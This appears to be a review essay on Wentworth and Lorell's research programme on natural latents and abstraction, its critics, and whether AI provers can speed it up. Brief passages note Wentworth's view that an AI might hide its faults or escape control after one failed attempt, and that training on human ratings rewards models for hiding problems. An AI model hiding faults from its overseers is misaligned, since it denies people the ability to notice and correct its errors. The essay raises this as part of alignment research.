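Nearly all functions are this sensitive to missing information, but a majority vote is an exception. If the million bits are random votes and you are missing 50 of them, you can still name the winner about 99.8% of the time. Any real observer is missing some information, so Wentworth suggests that natural concepts come from the rare insensitive functions. The energy of a gas would be one, since it is a sum over so many molecules that a few unknown ones hardly affect it.

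He didn't give a formal definition of insensitivity, and the discussion showed why one is needed. A reader gave the example of a long row of coins, where the laws of physics turn over a random but always even number of them at each step. The parity of the number of heads (whether it is odd or even) never changes, so it is conserved, just as energy is. But the reader pointed out that parity fails both of the conditions for a natural latent. Redundancy fails because all the coins but one reveal nothing about the parity. Mediation fails because, once you know the parity, all the coins but one determine the last. So a quantity that chaos leaves unchanged also has to show up in many places, which the redundancy condition already requires.

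Another reader proposed to find insensitive summaries with a standard tool called the information bottleneck. It compresses data X into a summary g(X) by maximizing

I(Y; g(X)) − β × I(g(X); X),

where Y is whatever you want to predict and β sets how much detail to throw away. The reader conceded that this is a way to find concepts and doesn't explain why they exist. Someone also has to choose Y and β, so it would need the same kind of outside help as the choice of observables does for natural latents.

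### Starting from what networks learn

In the "mind-first" approach, researchers would instead start by training networks on images or video of real physical systems. They would work out how the networks represent what they have learned, repeat this with different designs and datasets to see what stays the same, and then use those regularities to learn about the world. Someone who understands how a record press turns sound into grooves can build a player and hear music that is new to them. Similarly, Wentworth hopes to learn how structure in the environment gets into a network without first knowing what that structure is.

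This is a change from 2024, when he wrote that, roughly speaking, nobody could say anything useful about a network's representations without first having a decent account of the patterns they represent. That was one of his reasons for working on natural latents first. The two approaches are close to the halves of his 2023 "grand theorem", and he still expects progress on either to make the other much easier. But he no longer thinks researchers must finish the half about the environment before they look inside networks.

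He understands this side less well. He finds commutative diagrams, which express the requirement that two routes lead to the same result, promising as a basic tool. Causal abstraction uses the same requirement. When applied to networks, the diagrams have some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations, where only a few units are active at a time. He also thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably necessary. None of this answers the central question of how the environment's structure gets into the network. He recommended an earlier essay on the statistical mechanics of interfaces as a rough picture of what an answer might involve, but added that its approach was probably wrong.

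A reader of the 2025 review objected that singular learning theory in its basic form describes the wrong kind of learning. It describes Bayesian learning, which in effect tries every possible setting of a network's weights on all the data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from a single setting and repeatedly makes a small change that reduces the error, so it only gets information about settings near its path. Evolution is local in the same way. Training might therefore never be able to reach some solutions that fit the data very well.

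A lock with 1,000 on-off switches that opens only when all of them are right has about 10³⁰¹ combinations, so trying them at random is hopeless. If the lock clicks whenever a group of ten switches is right, you need at most 100 × 1,024 tries, or about 100,000. The reader argued that training a network is similar. If a solution has n parts that are useless until every one is in place, the number of training steps grows roughly as eᶜⁿ for some constant c. If training can find the solution in chunks that each reduce the error a little, the exponent depends on the size of the largest chunk instead of n. With 1,000 parts and chunks of at most 50, the number of steps falls from about e¹⁰⁰⁰ᶜ to about e⁵⁰ᶜ.

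The reader's example of a task whose solution has no useful chunks is subset parity, in which a network has to work out whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1s. Finding part of the subset doesn't improve the predictions at all, so gradient descent can't learn the task in any practical amount of time once the subset is large.

On this view, the important geometry includes the paths from one solution to another as well as the solutions themselves. The reader hadn't worked out the mathematics properly or tested the idea, but it is still a serious objection to using the basic theory as a picture of how networks learn. It is a smaller objection to Wentworth's research, since he had asked only for singular learning theory "or something like it". In 2023, he himself thought the theory had the right conceptual picture but wasn't convinced that its measurements were the right ones.

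The parity examples also suggest how the two approaches might be connected. Parity is hard to learn in small steps for much the same reason that it isn't redundant: no part of the data on its own gives any information about it. A concept that many parts of the data reveal should be easier for gradient descent to learn, because even a crude detector that looks at one part will reduce the error. This is only an analogy so far, but a proof for a realistic model of training would provide part of the link between natural latents and trained networks that Wentworth hoped for in 2023.

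### Plans and the use of AI in 2026

Neither Wentworth nor Lorell seems to have published a new plan or an account of their funding in 2026. Wentworth posted his last three reviews in the final days of December, so the next would not be due until the end of this month. He also writes about many other subjects. Of the 12 posts from January to July 2025 listed on his forum profile, johnswentworth, only two are about natural latents, and both offered bounties for proofs.

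The main result from either of them in 2026 is Lorell's August proof that approximate stochastic natural latents imply approximate deterministic ones, which he found after about a month of experiments with language models. The proof is a useful test of Wentworth's years-old claim that people's own understanding limits how much alignment research they can hand over to AI. He illustrated the claim in 2023 with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A better expert wouldn't help this client much. In 2025, he put the claim in more practical terms, saying that people need to understand enough to tell real progress from "slop".

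Lorell's proof avoided this problem because he and Wentworth had already stated the conjecture precisely in April 2025, and the Lean checker could reject any wrong answer. Language models may therefore provide some of the extra productivity the two hoped for, but mainly on questions that are already this well defined. The pair don't yet have a conjecture to give the models for the next foothold. Faster programming wouldn't help much either, judging by how they worked in 2023. They spent most of their time talking through how the mathematics would apply to cases such as a rigid object moving through a simulation, and coding a toy version generally took only a few days.

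## Is a general theory of abstraction within reach?

Part of a general theory of abstraction is probably within reach, since a handful of researchers have proved about one substantial theorem a year and AI can now help with the proofs. It will be harder to explain why the world suits concepts like "window" and "tree". Two outside reviews raised this problem in 2023, before natural latents existed, and natural latents haven't solved it.

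### The case for theory first

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that AI engineers have nothing comparable to Newton's laws in mechanical engineering, Maxwell's equations in electrical engineering or the periodic table in chemical engineering. Engineers in those fields can test a steel beam or a chemical reaction by itself and then predict how many such parts will behave together, so a new bridge usually stands up the first time. Probability theory and the theory of rational choice cover some of what AI engineers need to know about intelligent agents, but leave large gaps.

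He imagines engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. They should spend most of their time testing materials and working out how structures carry loads, which even Galileo partly got wrong, rather than putting up ever-taller buildings. They should start on the tower only near the end.

Trial and error also works only if people notice their mistakes and get another chance. Wentworth thinks every way AI could threaten human survival involves a breakdown of this process. An AI might hide its faults, or it might improve so quickly that people get only one attempt at controlling it. They would then have to rely on what they had learned from weaker systems, which might not carry over. He thinks extra effort does the most good on other problems, because ordinary development will fix whatever trial and error can fix.

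But engineers have sometimes built working machines before they had a good theory of them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824, and companies built today's AI models without a good theory of how they work. Wentworth himself makes an exception for software, which people rarely get right the first time, and he thinks AI is even worse. People could learn from a burst boiler and build a better one, but if a single failure of AI could be irreversible, there is a strong case for understanding AI first.

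This doesn't show that abstraction is the right place to start. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, drew a comparison with measure theory, the rigorous foundation of probability, which people don't need for a great deal of useful work in probability. They didn't think this refuted Wentworth, and they agreed that abstraction matters for several alignment problems. Wentworth replied that people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after they have repeatedly tried and failed to solve problems about agency directly. That may be true, but it is hard for others to check.

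### What Chan, Lang and Jenner found missing

Chan, Lang and Jenner separated two hypotheses that readers often treated as one. The universality hypothesis is that most minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system contain. The reviewers also divided Wentworth's programme into nine claims, some of which his own three-part summary had left out. One is that natural concepts form a short list and don't blend into each other. People track a gear's speed or its temperature, but someone could in principle track the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. If many minds used mixtures like this, their concepts wouldn't match.

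The reviewers also turned two of Wentworth's proof sketches, including the Telephone Theorem, into full proofs, which nobody else had done in the year and a half or so that the sketches had been public. The arguments connecting abstractions to redundancy were still sketches. Wentworth had also hoped to prove that abstractions lead to simple, well-understood families of probability distributions, but the proof had failed, and he told the reviewers there was an 80% chance that the claim was false. They rejected his estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

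Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced at the end of 2023, address the reviewers' objection about infinite systems. The earlier theorems described what happens at an infinite distance, but most useful concepts matter only at moderate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but noise wipes out every trace of it before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and admitted that finite systems had proved harder than he expected. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem now covers just two observables and has an explicit error bound. It doesn't settle whether the world has distinct levels of description or whether one level shades into the next. Condensation can represent distinct levels, but nobody has shown that they exist.

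The complaint about missing proofs is also mostly out of date. The main theorem has a four-step proof, and a computer has checked Lorell's proof from August 2026. In 2023, Wentworth defended his informal style, saying he added formality only once he had the right definitions, because a rigorous proof about the wrong definition is of little use. One reviewer agreed that people can be too precise, but warned that they can also err the other way and think about important problems for years without getting a usable result. The failure of the resampling proof in 2025 suggests that the reviewers were right to want more rigour.

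Their objection about the choice of variables still stands. Suppose two particles are both about a metre to your left or both about a metre to your right, with small, independent, normally distributed deviations. If the observables are the two positions, the side the particles are on is a nearly perfect natural latent. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its average position and the displacement from one particle to the other. You can tell the side from the average but not from the displacement, and the two are independent. With these observables, the only natural latent for the same particles is a constant.

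Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that no mind would have a reason to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. A physicist who works on how to divide a quantum state into branches said that researchers there have the same problem and also rely on spatial regions to solve it. The definition of natural latents fits this reply quite well, because recoding or even encrypting either observable by itself doesn't change the mediation or redundancy error. But the average position of two particles is an ordinary variable that combines two locations, and the reviewer pointed out that many small local changes can add up to one that mixes distant regions.

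The reviewers also objected that information theory ignores how a mind represents a concept. Wentworth agreed completely and said this problem had been his main work for the previous month. It was still on his list of open problems in the 2025 update.

Another gap is that nothing in the definition of a natural latent makes it small. Two copies of the same encyclopedia, for example, have a natural latent that consists of the entire text. Wentworth had written as if he had basically proved that distant parts of the world interact through small summaries, and he conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited". Whether most of the world allows short summaries is a question about physics that these theorems alone can't settle.

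The claim about a short list of concepts now has some support. Any two exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so two observers who start with the same pieces of a gear must agree on its speed and temperature taken together. The theorem doesn't separate the two quantities. Comparing the gear with its housing, which has the same temperature but doesn't turn, could separate them. But someone has to choose a useful second object, so the result again depends on the choice of observables.

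The reviewers worried that two years had passed without a major experiment, although Wentworth had sounded optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running some soon. More than three years after the review, the experiments are still few and small. The reviewers also thought that ordinary interpretability research was a better way to find out whether minds share concepts. Later work has supported this view, because most of the evidence on convergence published since the review comes from studies that didn't use the theorems.

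They had another disagreement with Wentworth about interpretability. They thought that if you understand a network's inputs and can trace how it transforms them, you can test ideas about what its internal states mean. Wentworth replied that a neural network is already a complete description of how it transforms its inputs, so if this were enough, there would be nothing left to interpret. He thought the method had worked only for small, simple parts, such as edge detectors, and failed in the later layers of vision networks. A reviewer agreed about the later layers and suggested that a theory of abstraction could help, because if researchers knew that part of a network was a natural abstraction, a few examples would be enough to identify which one.

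Readers of the review raised further problems:

- A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but you can't learn the number three by looking at one of them. Redundancy therefore fails for one of the most useful concepts there is, unless each observable is itself a set of three things. Wentworth listed abstraction in pure mathematics as missing from the theory in 2023.
- If the hypothesis is only about "most" minds, its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as an exception. Natural latents improve on this, because the theorems state which minds they cover.
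- The claim is about what minds learn, so the theory should show which abstractions a system can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation. The theorems still don't do this.

### Why Soares was unimpressed

Nate Soares of MIRI wanted the programme to succeed and had pursued a version of the same idea some years earlier. Like Wentworth, he started from the box of gas, and he hoped that concepts such as "window" and "tree" had something in common with the gas's energy. He questioned Wentworth during about 36 hours of disrupted travel, and came away thinking that Wentworth had good intuitions but claimed too much for his mathematics.

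His main technical complaint was that one of the central theorems held only for infinitely many variables, so it did not apply to a world with finitely many windows. Physicists often do the reverse, using equations that work well in finite cases and ignoring what happens at infinity. The reviewers raised the same objection about infinite systems, and natural latents answer it. For two large groups of windows, you could in principle calculate how nearly their shared properties form a natural latent.

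Soares's other, deeper complaint was that Wentworth came close to assuming his conclusion. Wentworth relied on a theorem that describes what follows if a short summary of the data contains nearly all its information about the hidden quantities. In a survey of people's heights, for example, the sample's average and spread contain nearly all its information about the average and spread in the population. Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist so often, and how to find them. Wentworth accepted that this was "a great big gap".

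Natural latents don't fill this gap. The theorems show what follows if a natural latent exists, but not why one should exist. Chaos explains this for a gas, but there is no comparable explanation for windows. Soares also suspected that the idea was circular, since you can't work out a window's typical features from other windows until you know which things are windows. This is another form of the problem of choosing observables.

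Soares illustrated his broader complaint about overselling with a different claim of Wentworth's, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because they sometimes turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose Alice and Bob are offered a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then a second deal with the roles reversed. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so each misses out on a $2 gain. But if Alice and Bob reason well, they will accept both deals or agree on a side payment. Wentworth changed his mind once Soares had reduced the claim to this example, which took several attempts. Soares didn't know of anyone else testing Wentworth's claims this way, but Gillen and Harwood have since done so for the resampling proof.

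Soares also predicted that if the definition were loosened enough to include windows, a huge number of abstractions would qualify, and a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Natural latents don't rule this out. Adragna later made a similar point about the many possible groups of dogs. Even so, Soares was glad overall that Wentworth was doing the work. He thought it was easier to learn not to read too much into a theorem than to acquire good research intuitions.

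### Does the theory generalize too quickly?

A reader of the 2025 update accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples straight to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon described in 1620. Bacon thought scientists should work up gradually through principles of intermediate generality. The reader, who also doubted that love and humour would be natural concepts for an AI, appears to be Simon Skade, whose forum posts on language and on orcas match a five-month project he mentions.

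He complained that natural latents lump together importantly different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", a distinction that students of formal semantics learn at the start. He would start by studying individual words in detail, then compare similar words and generalize slowly. He had tried something like this and not continued, so it is hard to say whether it would work better.

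The example of trees is a weaker objection than it looks. A particular tree can be a natural latent over its own parts, and the category can be a natural latent over many trees. The same theorem applies to both because it doesn't depend on what the observables are. But the theory may miss what is specific to each kind of concept. In an earlier discussion of word meanings, Wentworth accepted that analogies such as "butterfingers" make up a large part of language and are hard to handle without a general understanding of analogy.

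Another reader, who also devised the desert island example, doubted that there is a single theory to find. This reader argued that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for useful technologies or a strong economy, because many different ideas go into each. A mind's concepts depend on a great deal of structure that changes as the mind grows. The reader estimated that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and later said the number might be 1,000 but was very unlikely to be as low as 100.

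The first critic strongly disagreed with the estimate. He wasn't sure that the mathematics was useful, but thought Wentworth's philosophical work was very good by academic standards, partly because Wentworth writes clearly. He ranked Wentworth third among philosophers of alignment, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter. The second critic put Wentworth in the top ten for the understanding of alignment he has shown publicly. Both critics defended Wentworth more than natural latents, and neither Wentworth nor Lorell seems to have replied to the objection in that discussion.

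The comparison with technology is a good reason not to expect a recipe for concepts, but a theory can be general without providing one. Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine but doesn't tell anyone how to build one. The theorem that a mediator determines any redundant latent is general in the same way, because it restricts every pair of agents that meets its conditions, however their minds work. More results like it seem achievable. The second critic's argument counts more heavily against Wentworth's "abstraction thermometer", which would have to find the right concepts in any environment.

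Some critics doubt the examples from physics as well. *Abstractions are not Natural* covers similar ground to an earlier article arguing that natural abstractions depend on the observer. A later critic notes that even deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules involves choosing which states to group together and making an extra assumption about the early universe. If the observer's choices matter in describing a gas, they probably matter more in describing everyday objects such as windows.

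### People, results and time

Since 2021, researchers on natural latents, factored sets and condensation have produced six main results: the Telephone Theorem, the fundamental theorem of factored sets, the natural latent theorems, the factored space results, Eisenstat's agreement theorems and Lorell's computer-checked proof. That is about one result a year from a group that Shallow Review estimates at the equivalent of one to ten full-time people. This is a respectable rate for mathematics, but they have not produced a working tool.

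Other researchers have taken up the ideas on a small scale, mostly through fellowships and residencies. Lang worked on the 2023 review as part of a training programme for alignment researchers. Adragna studied the assumptions behind the natural abstraction hypothesis on a fellowship at Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents. The formal comparison of natural latents with condensation came out of a residency. This work has produced useful criticism and some independent proofs, but few people seem to have stayed to build on the theory. One of the 2023 reviewers later wrote that many junior researchers were excited about natural abstractions when the review came out, but that people had since come to discuss them much less. Skade left alignment research in August 2025 to explore advocacy for international coordination on AI.

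Many people think there is no longer time for this kind of work, which is roughly why MIRI parted with Garrabrant's team. Wentworth answers that even partial understanding is useful, because it helps engineers ask the right questions and know which failures to look for. He would like someone to always be assembling the best available alignment scheme in case time runs out, but doesn't think this should be the main focus. His answer would be more convincing if natural latents had already improved a method engineers use, but nobody seems to have reported such a case.

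### Can AI speed up the theory?

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, such as Lorell's, so the past rate of six results in six years may not predict future progress. Other questions are also precise enough for AI systems to attempt, such as what the smallest constant in Lorell's theorem is and Garrabrant's question of whether a computer can always infer temporal order.

The objections that have survived since 2023 are different, because nobody has turned them into precise conjectures. A prover can't prove anything about natural representations or reasonable choices of observables until someone defines those terms. Wentworth warns that inexperienced theorists go wrong mainly by adopting convenient mathematical definitions that don't match the thing they care about. A fast prover could help them build a large theory on such a definition. People also have to distinguish real progress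 from slop, and he thinks training on human ratings makes this harder because it rewards a model for hiding problems. A proof checker such as Lean catches errors in a proof but doesn't check whether the theorem is about anything useful.

Still, trying to prove theorems is one way to find out that a definition is wrong. KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence both turned out not to preserve the translation guarantee when two agents' predictions differ slightly. Researchers could ask an AI system for a proof or a counterexample for each of dozens of other candidate measures, which might take days, whereas the first two took months. That would be real progress on this problem, because researchers already know what they want to prove and lack only the right measure.

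It would help less with Soares's question of why the world allows short summaries of things like windows, because someone first has to say what a good answer would look like and check it against real objects or trained networks. Language models could help with that too, but nobody has shown that they can do it well enough to make up for the shortage of people.
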